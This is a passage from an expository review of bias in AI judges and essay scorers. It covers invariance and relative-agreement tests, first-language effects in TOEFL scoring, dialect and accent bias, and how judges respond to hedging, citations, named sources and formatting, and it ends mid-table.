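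The study measures style bias as the average absolute difference between a restyled version's score and a paraphrase's score. It uses a paraphrase for comparison because any rewriting might change the score a little. Across four general-purpose models, style affected clarity scores most, by 1.19 points on average. That may be fair, since wordy text can be less clear. But feasibility scores also changed by 0.70 points, although grander wording does not make an experiment easier to carry out.

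A judge can pass the invariance test by giving everything the same score. One model trained to review papers came close. When Ji and colleagues gave it background literature from the field, its scores varied by only 0.08 points with style, but it never scored the stronger of two ideas above the weaker one. The invariance test therefore needs to be paired with a second test that changes the reasons and checks that the score changes too. The four general-purpose models also did poorly on this second test, scoring the stronger version higher in only about half of the pairs.

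The measure ignores the direction of each difference, so a judge whose scores vary at random will look biased even if the differences cancel out. To detect cultural bias, researchers need to keep the plus or minus sign of each difference when they take the average, which then shows whether the judge tends to favour one style.

Versions A and B of the phone argument would also make a poor invariance test on their own, because they differ in several habits at once. A researcher would need arguments on many topics, with intermediate versions that change one habit at a time.

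### Comparing the judge with each panel

Human readers may respond to style too, so the relative agreement test compares the judge's score gap between two versions with the gap in each community's reference panel. Suppose a judge and two panels score the phone texts out of 10. The scores are invented.

| Rater | Version A | Version B | Gap (A − B) | Judge's gap minus panel's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
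| AI judge | 8.0 | 6.5 | 1.5 | |
| Panel one | 7.8 | 6.6 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Panel two | 7.2 | 7.4 | −0.2 | 1.7 |

The judge favours Version A slightly more than the first panel does and far more than the second. Average scores don't show this difference, because the judge's average for the two texts, 7.25, is 0.05 above the first panel's and 0.05 below the second's.

Crayton (2026) states in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* that the error in a measured difference equals the scorer's error in one condition minus its error in the other, a rule epidemiologists have long known in another form. Compared with panel two's scores, the judge scores Version A 0.8 too high and Version B 0.9 too low, so the error in the gap between A and B is 0.8 − (−0.9) = 1.7. If the judge had scored both versions 0.8 too high, the errors would have cancelled.

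Crayton's own case shows that high overall accuracy can hide a poor comparison. An automatic scorer checked whether AI models made unsupported claims about cities, films and scientists that did not exist. Its overall accuracy was high (an F1 score of 0.916, where 1 is perfect), but its rate of false alarms ranged from 2.6 to 33.3 percent depending on the prompt the models had received. On 300 matched cases, the scorer's labels showed a rise of 9.3 percentage points in such claims when the user sounded certain, while the reference rater's labels showed a rise of only 2.3 points. The reference rater was also a language model, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two was right.

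Merging the panels would also hide the problem in the phone example. If each panel supplied half of the raters, the combined gap would be 0.5 and the judge would exceed it by 1.0, a figure that describes neither community. If nine in ten raters came from panel one, the excess would fall to 0.44, and the judge would look fairly accurate because panel two had so few raters.

Differences in how widely scores are spread and disagreement within a panel can also distort the comparison. A judge that spreads its scores more widely than people do will show larger gaps of every kind. Suppose the standard deviation of scores for ordinary essays is 1.5 for the judge and 1.2 for each panel. Measured in standard deviations, the judge and panel one both have a gap of 1.0, so the excess of 0.3 disappears, but the judge's gap is still larger than panel two's. To account for disagreement among people, He and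 colleagues, in one of their analyses, treated the AI judge as one more rater among the humans instead of comparing it with a merged label. Researchers could do the same with score gaps. A gap of 1.5 is unremarkable in a panel whose members' own gaps range from 0 to 2.5.

The invariance and relative agreement tests can give conflicting results. Panel one scores Version A 1.2 points higher than Version B, although both give the same reasons, so a judge that copied the panel perfectly would fail the invariance test. A judge that gave both versions the same score would pass it but disagree with both panels. Relative agreement shows whose taste a judge shares, but whole communities can be wrong, as the Harvard logicians were about gambling. Invariance is the better test when a judge is rating soundness, but a judge rating persuasiveness should predict the panel's reaction.

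### A panel's taste can be a surprise

Panel two does not necessarily come from a country whose writers tend to delay their thesis. Suzuki (2011), in *Perceptions of the Qualities of Written Arguments by Japanese Students*, shows why researchers should measure a panel's taste instead of guessing it. Suzuki had earlier found that Japanese students wrote less directly than American students, and wanted to know whether Japanese students also preferred to read indirect arguments.

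In the study, 110 first-year students at a university in northern Japan read pairs of short arguments in Japanese about capital punishment. The two arguments in one pair made the same claim, gave the same two reasons and were nearly the same length, but one put the claim first and the other put it last. Students rated how strong, convincing and relevant each argument was on seven-point scales, giving the claim-first argument 4.78 on average and the claim-last argument 4.32. An AI judge that preferred an early claim by a similar amount would agree with these students.

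This seems to conflict with the preferences of the untrained Japanese students in Kobayashi and Rinnert's experiment, but perhaps they disliked the American version's repetition and firm stand more than its early thesis. Suzuki's result covers only one topic and one university, and the students filled in the questionnaire during an English class, which might have made them think of English conventions.

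Another pair of arguments in the same experiment shows how a difference in substance can be mistaken for one in style. Suzuki counted an argument that gives no reasons for its claim as a kind of indirect argument, and students rated it 3.86, compared with 4.47 for one with reasons. An AI judge with the same preference would be responding to soundness, so researchers who treated that pair as a test of directness would wrongly report a bias.

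### Hard cases

Hedging is hard to test because it can express real uncertainty. Ji and colleagues treated more confident wording as a change of style, and their checkers thought that 92.5 percent of the overconfident versions kept the original substance. But replacing "may" with "will" also changes the claim. Researchers can handle this by comparing a firm and a hedged version with strong evidence, then the same two with weak evidence. A good judge should score hedging more favorably when the evidence is weak. If it prefers the firm version by the same amount in both cases, it is rewarding firmness itself.

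A late thesis can slow readers down. Suzuki cites an experiment by Britt and Larson (2003) in which American students read arguments faster, and remembered them better, when the claim came first. A head teacher with forty letters to read therefore has a good reason to prefer Version A. An AI judge may count this advantage when scoring usefulness to busy readers, but should not count it when scoring strength of reasoning, because it doesn't show that Version A has better evidence. The advantage may also be smaller for readers who are used to waiting for the claim.

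Some tests are meant to measure English academic writing. If universities expect an early thesis, a student who delays it hasn't yet learned something such a test is supposed to check, so a lower mark is accurate. The Center for Assessment's *Evolving Expectations for Fairness in Testing* states the general rule that traits irrelevant to what a test measures should neither help nor hinder anyone. Heavy reading demands are therefore unfair in a mathematics test but not in a reading test. Similarly, the same essay score can be a fair measure of academic English and a biased measure of reasoning, which becomes a problem when an employer or a scholarship committee uses it to judge reasoning.

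Translation can change an argument's tone before the judge sees it. If a translator renders the Turkish verb ending for hearsay as "apparently", the English sentence may sound more doubtful than the Turkish one. If the translator leaves the ending out, the English no longer shows that the writer heard the claim from someone else. Either way, a judge could score the English text correctly and still be wrong about the writer's argument. Bilingual readers who compare the tone of both texts could catch some of these changes, so that researchers don't blame the judge for the translator's choices.

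### Whether announcing a standard makes it fair

One view is that a judge may favor any style as long as everyone knows the rules. If the rubric says to state the thesis in the first paragraph, all writers face the same demand and can meet it. This resembles what the American testing organization ETS describes as the traditional view of fairness, which is based on equal treatment and uses writing guidelines, statistical checks and reviews to keep bias out of test materials. People can also challenge an explicit rule. If a rubric accepts every way of organizing an essay, raters may fall back on tastes that nobody has written down.

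Critics reply that the rule needs a justification, because writers who grew up with it follow it without effort, while others have to learn it and not everyone has had the chance. ETS notes that a growing number of people in educational measurement want tests to do more to promote equity, though it admits that it is unclear how to do this in practice. The Conference on College Composition and Communication, an organization of American writing teachers, urges its members to support multilingual students who bring their own linguistic and cultural resources into their English writing. A rule that forbids students from using these resources would exclude something valuable, even though it would treat everyone equally.

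According to *Educational Measurement* (2026), the testing profession's published standards describe several views of fairness, including equitable treatment during testing, absence of measurement bias and access to what the test is meant to measure. Announcing a rule helps mainly with equitable treatment. A contest in "clear thinking" that takes off marks for stating the thesis late still has measurement bias, even if the entry form states the rule.

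The critics seem right that a justification is needed, but it need not be complicated. A writer from any tradition can understand and weigh a reason like "Our readers have forty letters to get through", whereas "This is how good writing looks" gives them nothing to weigh. The defence from announcement doesn't apply to reward models, because they have no published rubric and the people who use the resulting chat model never agreed to one.

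### American and Chinese panels

The clearest example of how the choice of panel affects a verdict of bias comes from a study of images. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges on 626 items, each a computer-generated picture with a question that called for an evaluation. Half the pictures showed American food, clothing or buildings, and half showed counterparts from mainland China. They were looking for disagreements like the one over convenience-store food, which Americans tend to associate with low quality and people in mainland China tend to associate with fresh, reliable meals.

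Five American and five mainland Chinese raters, all aged 24 to 30 and familiar with both cultures, scored every item from 1 to 5. Raters within each panel agreed well with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese, where 1 is perfect agreement), but there was almost no agreement between the panels. The two panels' ratings correlated at −0.12 and differed by 1.77 points on average, although both panels recognized which culture each picture came from.

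Six models then rated the same items, three from American developers and three from Chinese ones, under ten different prompts. The table gives the average distance between the models' ratings and each panel's:

| Pictures | Error against the American panel | Error against the Chinese panel |
|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 |

A researcher who used only the Chinese panel would have found errors of about one point for both kinds of picture and little cause for concern. The same models would have looked twice as inaccurate on Chinese pictures if the researcher had used only the American panel.

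Under the relative agreement test, the direction of the models' bias depends on which panel is the reference. On average, the American panel rated American pictures 2.20 points above Chinese ones, the Chinese panel rated them 0.85 points below, and the models rated them 0.16 points above. The models therefore favour Chinese pictures by 2.04 points relative to the American panel, and American pictures by 1.01 points relative to the Chinese panel.

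Lee and colleagues identify two faults in the models. First, the models rarely give low scores. Only 6 to 16 percent of their ratings were a 1 or a 2. The Chinese panel gave the higher ratings on most of the disputed items, so a judge that avoids low scores will match that panel more closely even without a bias toward Chinese food or fashion. Second, the researchers argue, the models have a real bias toward one culture's norms. When told to answer as a typical American would, five of the six models still rated Chinese pictures more like the Chinese panel did. Showing the models sample ratings from either panel made this bias slightly stronger.

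The evidence for this second fault is weaker because the instruction never corrected the first, the models' generosity. On items that the American panel had rated 2 or lower, models answering as Americans gave such low ratings only 22 to 27 percent of the time at best. That generosity could explain much of the remaining lean. The developer's country made little difference, about 0.1 points, and Lee and colleagues could not see the training data that might have explained it.

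None of this shows how AI judges treat arguments. Pictures of two different meals have no shared reasons to hold fixed, so the experiment could not include an invariance test. Lee and colleagues also chose many of the items because they expected the panels to disagree, so the lean may differ in size or direction on other material, and ten raters can't represent two countries. A smaller check with 60 real photographs gave a similar pattern. Lee and colleagues' main recommendation, to report a judge's agreement with each panel separately, also applies to written arguments. In the phone example, that would mean publishing both the 0.3 and the 1.7.

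## AI scores for writers of different language backgrounds

Studies of real essays usually have only one panel of human raters, but they often record each writer's first language, so researchers can check whether an AI judge departs from the human scores more for some groups than for others. The largest study of this kind found that an AI judge favoured speakers of European languages over those of East Asian languages, even when human raters had put their essays in the same band. It is hard to tell whether this is bias, because the essays may have differed in quality.

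### An AI judge and 12,100 TOEFL essays

In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) tested Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, after training it further on 480 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. Each training example contained the official rubric, the topic, the essay and the human score, and the model learned to reply with only a score. It then scored 12,100 other TOEFL essays from 2006 and 2007, 1,100 by speakers of each of 11 first languages. The essays were short arguments for or against statements such as "Young people enjoy life more than older people do." None of the eight topics had appeared in the training essays, and the model did about equally well on all of them.

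At least two trained raters from ETS, which runs the test, had scored each essay from 1 to 5. The public collection replaces these scores with three bands: low (1.0 to 2.0), medium (2.5 to 3.5) and high (4.0 to 5.0). Gayed sorted the model's scores into the same bands. The model's band matched the raters' band for 78 percent of the essays and was almost never off by more than one.

### Why the comparison has to stay within bands

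Average scores for each language would be a poor measure of bias, because the groups' essays were not equally good by ETS's standard. The raters put 61 percent of German speakers' essays in the high band and 17 percent of Japanese speakers', so even a perfectly accurate judge would give the German speakers a higher average.

Overall accuracy can also mislead, because it depends on how each group's essays are spread across the score bands. The model agreed with the raters on 58 percent of low-band essays, 85 percent of medium-band essays and 73 percent of high-band essays. Two thirds of the Chinese speakers' essays were in the medium band, while over a quarter of the Arabic speakers' were in the low band. If the model's rates for each band were the same for every language, it would agree with the raters on 79.5 percent of Chinese speakers' essays and 75.4 percent of Arabic speakers'. The actual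 figures were 78.5 and 76.1 percent, so the mix of bands can account for the whole difference.

Gayed therefore compared essays within each band. In the medium band, the model agreed with the raters on 92 percent of Japanese speakers' essays and 64 percent of German speakers'. In the high band, it agreed on 52 percent of Japanese speakers' essays and 86 percent of German speakers'. These differences don't show up in the overall agreement rates, which were similar for the two groups, at 79 and 77 percent. The model often scored German speakers' essays as high when the raters had scored them as medium, and Japanese speakers' essays as medium when the raters had scored them as high.

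The same pattern appears in the model's half-point scores when the languages are grouped by region. Gayed compared speakers of the four European languages (German, French, Spanish and Italian) with speakers of the three East Asian ones (Japanese, Korean and Chinese). The European-language speakers' essays scored higher in every band. The gap was widest among medium essays (0.33 points), slightly smaller among high ones (0.30) and smallest among low ones (0.21).

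Such a gap can decide which band a writer near a cutoff is placed in. Of the essays by speakers of European languages that ETS's raters had put in the low band, the model left 48.3 percent there and moved nearly all the others up to medium. It left 66.0 percent of the low-band essays by speakers of East Asian languages where they were. Of the essays that the raters had put in the high band, the model kept about 79 percent of those by speakers of European languages and 56 percent of those by speakers of East Asian languages, and moved the rest down.

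### A poor fit for West and East

Gayed also calculated an offset for each language, which is how far its speakers' essays scored above or below the average for their band. Offsets are measured in standard deviations of the model's scores within a band.

| First language | Offset | Share of essays that ETS rated high |
|---|---|---|
| German | +0.55 | 61.2% |
| French | +0.32 | 41.8% |
| Hindi | +0.29 | 58.4% |
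| Spanish | +0.11 | 41.6% |
| Italian | −0.01 | 28.5% |
| Turkish | −0.01 | 35.8% |
| Telugu | −0.10 | 31.5% |
| Chinese | −0.23 | 25.0% |
| Arabic | −0.24 | 18.1% |
| Japanese | −0.34 | 17.1% |
| Korean | −0.34 | 23.0% |

The order of the languages was much the same in all three bands, so the offsets are not random noise. But they don't divide neatly into West and East. The offsets were more favorable to Hindi speakers than to Spanish speakers, and were similar for Italian and Turkish speakers. The offsets for Hindi and Telugu, both languages of India, differ by 0.39.

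The last column of the table predicts the offsets better than geography does, with a correlation of 0.94. The model gave the most generous scores to the groups whose essays ETS's raters had rated highest. Hindi and Italian speakers seem like exceptions to the geographic pattern, but they fit this one, since Hindi speakers wrote twice as many high-band essays as Italian speakers.

### Better essays or a biased judge?

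Gayed offers two explanations and concludes that the available data can't separate them. One is that the broad bands hide real differences in quality. A high-band essay may have earned anything from 4.0 to 5.0, and if German speakers' essays were mostly near the top of that range and Japanese speakers' near the bottom, an accurate model would score the two groups differently. The other is that the model is biased, responding to organization, sentence structure or typical errors in ways the rubric doesn't justify.

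Hidden differences in quality within the bands would produce a high correlation like the 0.94 found here, because a group that writes many excellent essays probably also has more essays near the top of each band. But a rough calculation suggests that these differences can't explain the whole gap. If the raters' scores for each region followed a bell curve, the share of essays in each band would imply that European-language essays were better by about 0.01 points within the low band, 0.08 within the medium band and 0.15 within the high band. The gaps in the model's scores were larger, at 0.21, 0.33 and 0.30.

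Human error could explain some of the remaining gap. Raters sometimes mark a decent essay too harshly, and these make up a larger share of the low-scoring essays in a group that rarely writes weak ones. A model that scored every essay correctly would then appear to score that group too high. If a fifth of the variation in the human scores were error (a guess, but not an extreme one), the expected gaps would rise to about 0.11, 0.16 and 0.22 points. Hidden quality and human error might together explain half of the gap or somewhat more. The rest could be bias, or the guesses behind the calculation could be wrong.

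Two essays by French speakers show that the human bands are not always a reliable guide. They were the only essays that ETS had rated low and the model rated high. Gayed read them and found that both had a clear position and well-developed reasons. Both also broke off mid-sentence, so the raters may have seen a different text from the one in the collection, or may have penalized an unfinished answer.

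Gayed did find evidence against a third explanation, that the model favours speakers of the languages most common in its training essays. Chinese speakers had written 83 of the 480 training essays, more than any other group in the table, yet their offset was negative. Korean and Spanish speakers had written similar numbers, 56 and 52, but their offsets had opposite signs. However, Gayed counted the training essays without comparing their scores. If the Korean speakers' training essays had mostly earned low marks, the model could have learned to give lower scores to essays that seemed to be by Korean speakers.

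ETS's original scores would help show whether the offsets reflect quality, because they would show where each group's essays fell within its band. New ratings of a sample of the essays would also help. Several raters per essay would be better than one, since averaging reduces human error, and the raters should not know the writer's first language. If the offsets disappeared among essays with the same average rating, the model would have been detecting quality. If they remained, the model's scores would depart from trained human judgment, although the raters might have their own rhetorical preferences.

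### Other tests of learners' essays

An earlier study also found that an AI judge scored German speakers generously. In *Enhancing GPT-based automated essay scoring*, Liu, Qi and Lu (2025) used a version of GPT-3.5 that they had trained on TOEFL essays. They tested it on 880 essays from the same public collection, 220 each by Chinese, French, German and Spanish speakers. According to Gayed, the model gave all four groups higher scores than the human raters had, and German speakers gained the most, at 0.29 standard deviations. Only four of the German speakers' essays were in the low band, and the model rated all four as medium.

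Gayed takes the agreement between two quite different models as a sign that something in the writing causes the effect. That seems right, but the cause could be the quality of the writing. Both studies used the same collection and broad bands, so differences in quality within a band would look like generous scoring in both. Liu, Qi and Lu also compared the groups without separating the bands, and trained their model on essays by speakers of the same four languages.

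If AI judges are biased, grammar is a plausible source. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, had five open models score separate qualities of learners' essays. On a collection of 6,482 essays, the best model scored grammar 1.04 points lower than human raters on a five-point scale, but cohesion only 0.12 points lower. On another collection, its scores were 0.50 points below the human scores for language, 0.24 below for organization, and 0.18 above for content. Such a judge would give lower scores to a group that makes more grammatical mistakes than other groups in the same band, regardless of where the writers put the thesis.

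But the prompt affected these results. When the model received a full rubric instead of just the names of the qualities, its cohesion scores fell to 0.55 points below human scores. Kucia and colleagues suggest that human raters are more lenient with learners, while a model given no information about the writer may judge by the standard of a native speaker's English. They did not compare first languages. Gayed's model had learned from human scores, so it may have picked up some of the raters' leniency.

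Concern about group differences is older than language models. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2012), in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, compared human scores with those from e-rater on the TOEFL and the GRE, a test for applicants to graduate school. E-rater is ETS software that scores essays from measurable features such as grammatical errors and vocabulary. Human and software scores agreed closely for most groups, but not for writers from some countries. Writers from mainland China, for instance, tended to get higher scores from the software than from people. Gayed's model has a negative offset for Chinese speakers, so the direction of a gap evidently depends on the scorer as well as the writers.

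### When a model can tell that a writer is not a native speaker

A model might also lower or raise a score because it has guessed something about the writer. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in GPT-4o. They used 5,592 argumentative essays by American school students on six topics. About 10 percent of the writers were not native English speakers. GPT-4o guessed whether each writer was a native speaker in one session and scored the essay from 1 to 6 in another.

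GPT-4o correctly guessed whether the writer was a native speaker for 75 to 87 percent of the essays on each topic, but on five of the six topics it would have done better by answering "native" every time. Its scores were further from the human scores for non-native writers than for native writers, by 0.21 points on average, when it had guessed correctly. There was hardly any difference between the two groups when it had guessed wrongly or was unsure.

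The published regression figures give a clearer picture when added up:

| Writer | GPT-4o guessed correctly | GPT-4o guessed wrongly or was unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Non-native speaker | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Native speaker | 0.29 | 0.46 |

These are average scoring errors in points, though Yang and colleagues don't explain whether a positive error means the score was too high or too low. GPT-4o's classifications were very rarely uncertain, so nearly all the native speakers in the last column are students it misclassified as non-native. The average errors were therefore larger for writers GPT-4o classified as non-native, correctly or not.

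This could mean that the guess affects the score, or that the essays that look non-native probably contain more mistakes or unusual phrases, which could affect the score directly. The result also varied by topic. Correct recognition was associated with larger scoring errors for non-native writers on three topics, smaller errors on one, and no reliable difference on the other two. Two thirds of the non-native writers wrote about a single topic, distance learning, so that topic strongly influences the total.

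Not every study finds a difference between language groups. In a 2023 study by Yancey and others, cited by Yang and colleagues, GPT-4 rated short essays by learners of English, and its bias did not vary significantly with their first language. Researchers could directly test whether recognizing a writer's language background affects a model's scores by giving it the same essay several times and changing only the description of the writer.

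### The same words in another dialect or accent

Two studies that drew attention in November 2026 come closer to such a test because they hold the meaning or the words constant. They build on a method from the 1960s in which people hear the same message in different accents or languages and rate the speaker.

Abdullah and Orji (2026), of Dalhousie University in Canada, adapted the method for ten open models in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*. They took 260 African American English sentences from Twitter, along with versions in standard American English. A language model then wrote versions in Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, and two native speakers checked them. The researchers presented each sentence as the words of a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, and measured how likely each of the ten models was to continue with adjectives such as "reliable"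 or "shady".

The models were roughly 17 percent more likely to produce a negative adjective after African American English than after standard American English, and 13 percent more likely after Nigerian Pidgin. When the models described a neighbour, "shady" rose most for African American English, while "foreign" more than doubled for Nigerian Pidgin. The models did not penalize every departure from American usage, since negative adjectives were about 15 percent less likely after Nigerian Standard English than after standard American English.

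Orji slightly overstates the case in Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) by saying that any difference "has to come from the dialect and nothing else." The probabilities also changed when the researchers replaced the dialect with a trivial preference, such as liking red or blue, and the effects of dialect were only modestly larger.

Unfamiliarity may also explain part of the effect. African American English and Nigerian Pidgin were much harder for the models to predict than the two standard varieties. For Nigerian Pidgin, the models raised the probability of opposite adjectives, such as "loud" and "quiet", by almost the same amount, which looks more like confusion than prejudice. The results for African American English fit prejudice better, because positive adjectives became less likely and negative ones more likely.

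These models produced adjectives rather than scores, and none of them had to choose a tenant or grade a text. *Rejected Dialects*, by Mire, Aysola and colleagues, studies scores, using paired texts in mainstream and African American English to examine bias in reward models.

Schlosser (2026) reports in *Accent bias* that, in the University of Washington accent study, Google's and OpenAI's models gave Chinese and Nigerian speakers lower scores than American and British speakers in interviews and tests, although everyone read the same script. Some of this gap could be legitimate in a speaking test meant to measure pronunciation, but it would be harder to defend in a job interview where the employer wants to know what the applicant has to say.

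### Separating style from everything else

These dialect and accent experiments suggest that a model can respond to who seems to be speaking, but they can't show how it responds to different ways of arguing, because every speaker makes the same points in the same order. For example, a Nigerian speaker and a British speaker reading the same script put the thesis in the same place.

The essay studies have the opposite problem, because the groups may differ in grammar, length and the quality of their reasons as well as in organization. They may not even differ much in organization, since many Japanese students put their claim first even when writing in Japanese, and people who take the TOEFL may have practised the kind of essay that scores well on it. So Japanese speakers' negative offset is not evidence that the model gives lower scores for a delayed thesis.

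Gayed has released the trained model, so other researchers could try to separate these causes. They could have it score essays from each language group in their original form, with the grammar corrected, with the thesis moved to the opening, and with both changes. If correcting the grammar removed most of the gap between groups, the model would mainly be responding to errors. If moving the thesis removed most of it, organization would be the better explanation. If neither did, the cause might be vocabulary or the quality of the reasons.

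The editors would have to leave everything else unchanged, which is difficult when a mistake makes a sentence ambiguous. Human raters should also score all four versions. Kobayashi's readers in Japan gave essays with grammatical errors lower marks for content, so an AI judge that does the same may have learned to do so from people.

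## How AI judges respond to confidence, authority and format

Real essays differ in too many ways at once to isolate the effect of any one feature, so some researchers write their own test texts and change one feature at a time. They have tested hedging, citations, named sources, tone, layout and length this way. The results vary between models and sometimes reverse from one generation to the next, so a finding about one AI judge is a poor guide to another. There seems to be no published experiment on where the thesis is placed, which is the best-known difference between writing traditions.

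### Hedged answers in four languages

*Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (Datta and Baitalik, 2026) tested whether an AI judge marks down correct answers that sound unsure. Datta and Baitalik wrote a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 320 short factual questions. They put every answer in an assertive form and a hedged form, which began with a phrase such as "I think" or "probably", in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English). The judge, GPT-4o-mini, saw the question, a reference answer and one of the resulting 5,120 answers, and said whether that answer was correct.

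A pilot with 80 items seemed to show a strong bias against hedged answers. The judge accepted 19 of the 20 correct assertive answers (95 percent) but only 12 of the 20 correct hedged ones (60 percent). When Datta and Baitalik read through the errors, they found that some of the Hindi templates were unnatural or ambiguous, so the judge could have misread them. They rewrote the templates in simpler language and added automatic checks. On the full set, the penalty for hedging disappeared. The judge accepted 99.84 percent of the correct assertive answers and 99.92 percent of the correct hedged ones, rejecting two and one respectively. The pilot had used only five questions, so some of its gap may have been due to chance rather than the templates.

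Hedges are especially risky to translate because languages mark uncertainty in different ways, as the Turkish verb endings show. If the hedged template is clumsy in one language, the judge will seem biased against speakers of that language who hedge. Researchers could write several templates for each style and check that the gap appears with all of them. Native speakers could also compare how natural the two styles sound. Small errors in an answer key also matter. Seven of the judge's ten remaining mistakes came from one question, where the benchmark counted "Luna" as a wrong name for the Moon.

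One effect, a preference for assertive answers, remained after the repairs. When the judge compared two correct answers, one assertive and one hedged, it chose the assertive one in 1,276 of 1,280 cases and declared a tie in the other four. It was supposed to pick the more correct answer or declare a tie, so it should have declared a tie every time. When both answers were wrong, it did declare a tie in 1,134 of 1,280 cases. However, a wrong assertive answer beat a correct hedged one in only 2 of 1,280 cases.

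Datta and Baitalik therefore describe confidence as a tie-breaker. A tie-breaker could matter more for arguments than for facts. Two competent essays on the same question are often close in quality, whereas a factual answer is usually right or wrong, so a tie-breaker would decide more comparisons between essays. On the other hand, "probably" is a slight flaw when the answer is known, while the "perhaps" in Version B may suit its evidence. The experiment used one small model and one prompt, and it doesn't show how a judge would treat hedging that fits the evidence.

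*Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) separates hedges that report on the evidence, such as "some studies suggest", from "performed hesitancy", which sounds unsure without saying what is uncertain or why. In a comparison of 225 argumentative texts, those by language models contained performed hesitancy at twice the human rate, though the prompt had told the models to engage honestly with uncertainty, which may have encouraged it. A test of how AI judges respond to hedging should include both kinds, because a good judge would discount empty hedges but give weight to informative ones.

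### Citations

Earlier research suggested that AI judges trusted citations too readily. In 2024, Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues reported that fake references swayed both AI and human judges. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff report a similar test they ran in October 2026 on two older models and five current ones. They found that the current models react in the opposite way.

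The experiment used 150 questions, each with two answers, one labelled better than the other in an existing dataset. A language model invented a book, a web address and a quotation from a famous person to support each answer. The judges chose between the two answers without any citation, then with a citation added to one of them. The table shows how much adding a citation to an answer changed its share of the verdicts, in percentage points.

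| Judge | Citation on the worse answer | Citation on the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +12 | +6 |
| GPT-4o | −13 | −14 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −36 | −32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −19 | −36 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −14 | −39 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −22 | −38 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −22 | −36 |

Only GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded citations. The typical 2026 judge chose the better answer 67 percent of the time when neither answer had a citation, 89 percent when only the worse answer had one, and 31 percent when only the better answer had one. An experiment that added citations only to worse answers would have made these judges look more accurate because they avoided answers with citations.

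They may not have been wrong to do so. The citations were fake, and some were absurd. One answer, about a young bird leaving its nest, came with a quotation from Nelson Mandela. A judge that detects an invented source has good reason to mark the answer down. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that only a test with real citations could show whether the judges penalize all citations or only fake ones. This matters to writers who have learned to rely on authorities, because a judge that penalizes every citation would mark them down even when their sources are real.

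*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) tested real citations as well as invented ones, though it measured errors in models' answers instead of judging scores. Seven models were given true and false claims with a real citation, an invented one or none. On true claims, invented citations made all seven models err more often, by 3 to 22 percentage points, and real citations made six of them err more often. On false claims, invented citations reduced errors by Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini, but increased errors by three others.

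Llama, Claude and GPT seem less likely to accept a claim when it comes with a citation of any kind, whether or not the claim is true. That would fit the behaviour of the newer judges. But some of the real citations came from unrelated subjects, so a model could reasonably have treated them as suspect. Khurana and colleagues also varied the journal's prestige and the region suggested by the author's surname, but neither made much difference for these models.

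None of this closely matches the experiments on French, Dutch and British readers, which varied whether a professor's field was relevant to the claim. An AI judge might discount an invented book and still give proper weight to a real linguist's view on a question about language.

### The same argument under different names

A named source can change a judge's score even when the argument stays the same. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) summarizes a preregistered experiment in which AI models rated six fixed arguments from 0 to 1. Two were about American AI policy, two about Germany's constitutional limit on public debt and two about Swiss nuclear energy. The researcher attributed each argument to different organizations and collected 2,976 ratings.

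GPT-6 Sol gave an argument based on national security an average score of 0.359 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an American antiwar group, and 0.639 when it was attributed to College Republicans. An argument based on civil rights scored 0.742 under CODEPINK's name and 0.721 under the Republicans', so a simple dislike of CODEPINK can't explain the difference. The score seems to depend on whether the organization would be expected to make that argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5's and Claude Sonnet 5's ratings of some of the German and Swiss arguments also depended on whether the text matched its source, while GPT-4o's ratings showed little sign of this.

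An unexpected source can raise or lower an AI judge's score for an argument. In an earlier, exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4 lowered its score for an argument to keep the German debt limit when the named source was a Social Democrat, on the grounds that the argument did not fit her party's usual position. In another run, it raised its score for an argument to reform the limit when the source was Christian Lindner, a politician known for fiscal conservatism, on the grounds that such a change of mind made the argument more credible.

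Loi argues that AI models should not ignore sources altogether. When readers can't check a claim, it helps to know who is making it and what they stand to lose. But the models mixed up two questions, whether CODEPINK would really have written the argument and how well its reasons support its conclusion. Karaslaan and colleagues' model of Turkish and English-speaking readers uses separate numbers for trust in the source and the strength of the argument. An AI judge could also report the two separately.

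AI judges can also confuse a person's nationality with their opinions. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Germani and Spitale had AI models rate their agreement with various statements. According to Loi, a statement supporting Taiwan's independence received 85 percent agreement with no source and 0 percent when it was attributed to "a person from China". The explanation in the model's output was that a Chinese person would be expected to share the government's position. Vaguer labels had much less effect. For example, the average agreement of OpenAI's o3-mini changed by less than one point when the source was just "a person".

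Models also respond to what other people supposedly think, although current chat models do so only slightly. Lukassen and colleagues added a sentence claiming that 60 to 90 percent of people preferred the worse answer. After subtracting the changes that occur when a judge sees the same prompt twice, they found that GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 15 verdicts in 100 and the five current chat models changed between 1 and 6. A judge can be far more open to an appeal to popularity than the model it was built from. Two judges built on Qwen3.8-27B, and trained to return a probability for each option instead of writing a reply, changed 26 and 27 verdicts in 100, compared with 6 for Qwen3.8-27B itself.

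### Layout, length and tone

Layout can affect a judge's verdict even when the content is the same. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, a simple code for headings, bold type and bullet points. The style score is the share of verdicts for the markdown version minus the share for plain prose, so a judge with no preference would score 0. The length score is the share for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one.

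| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
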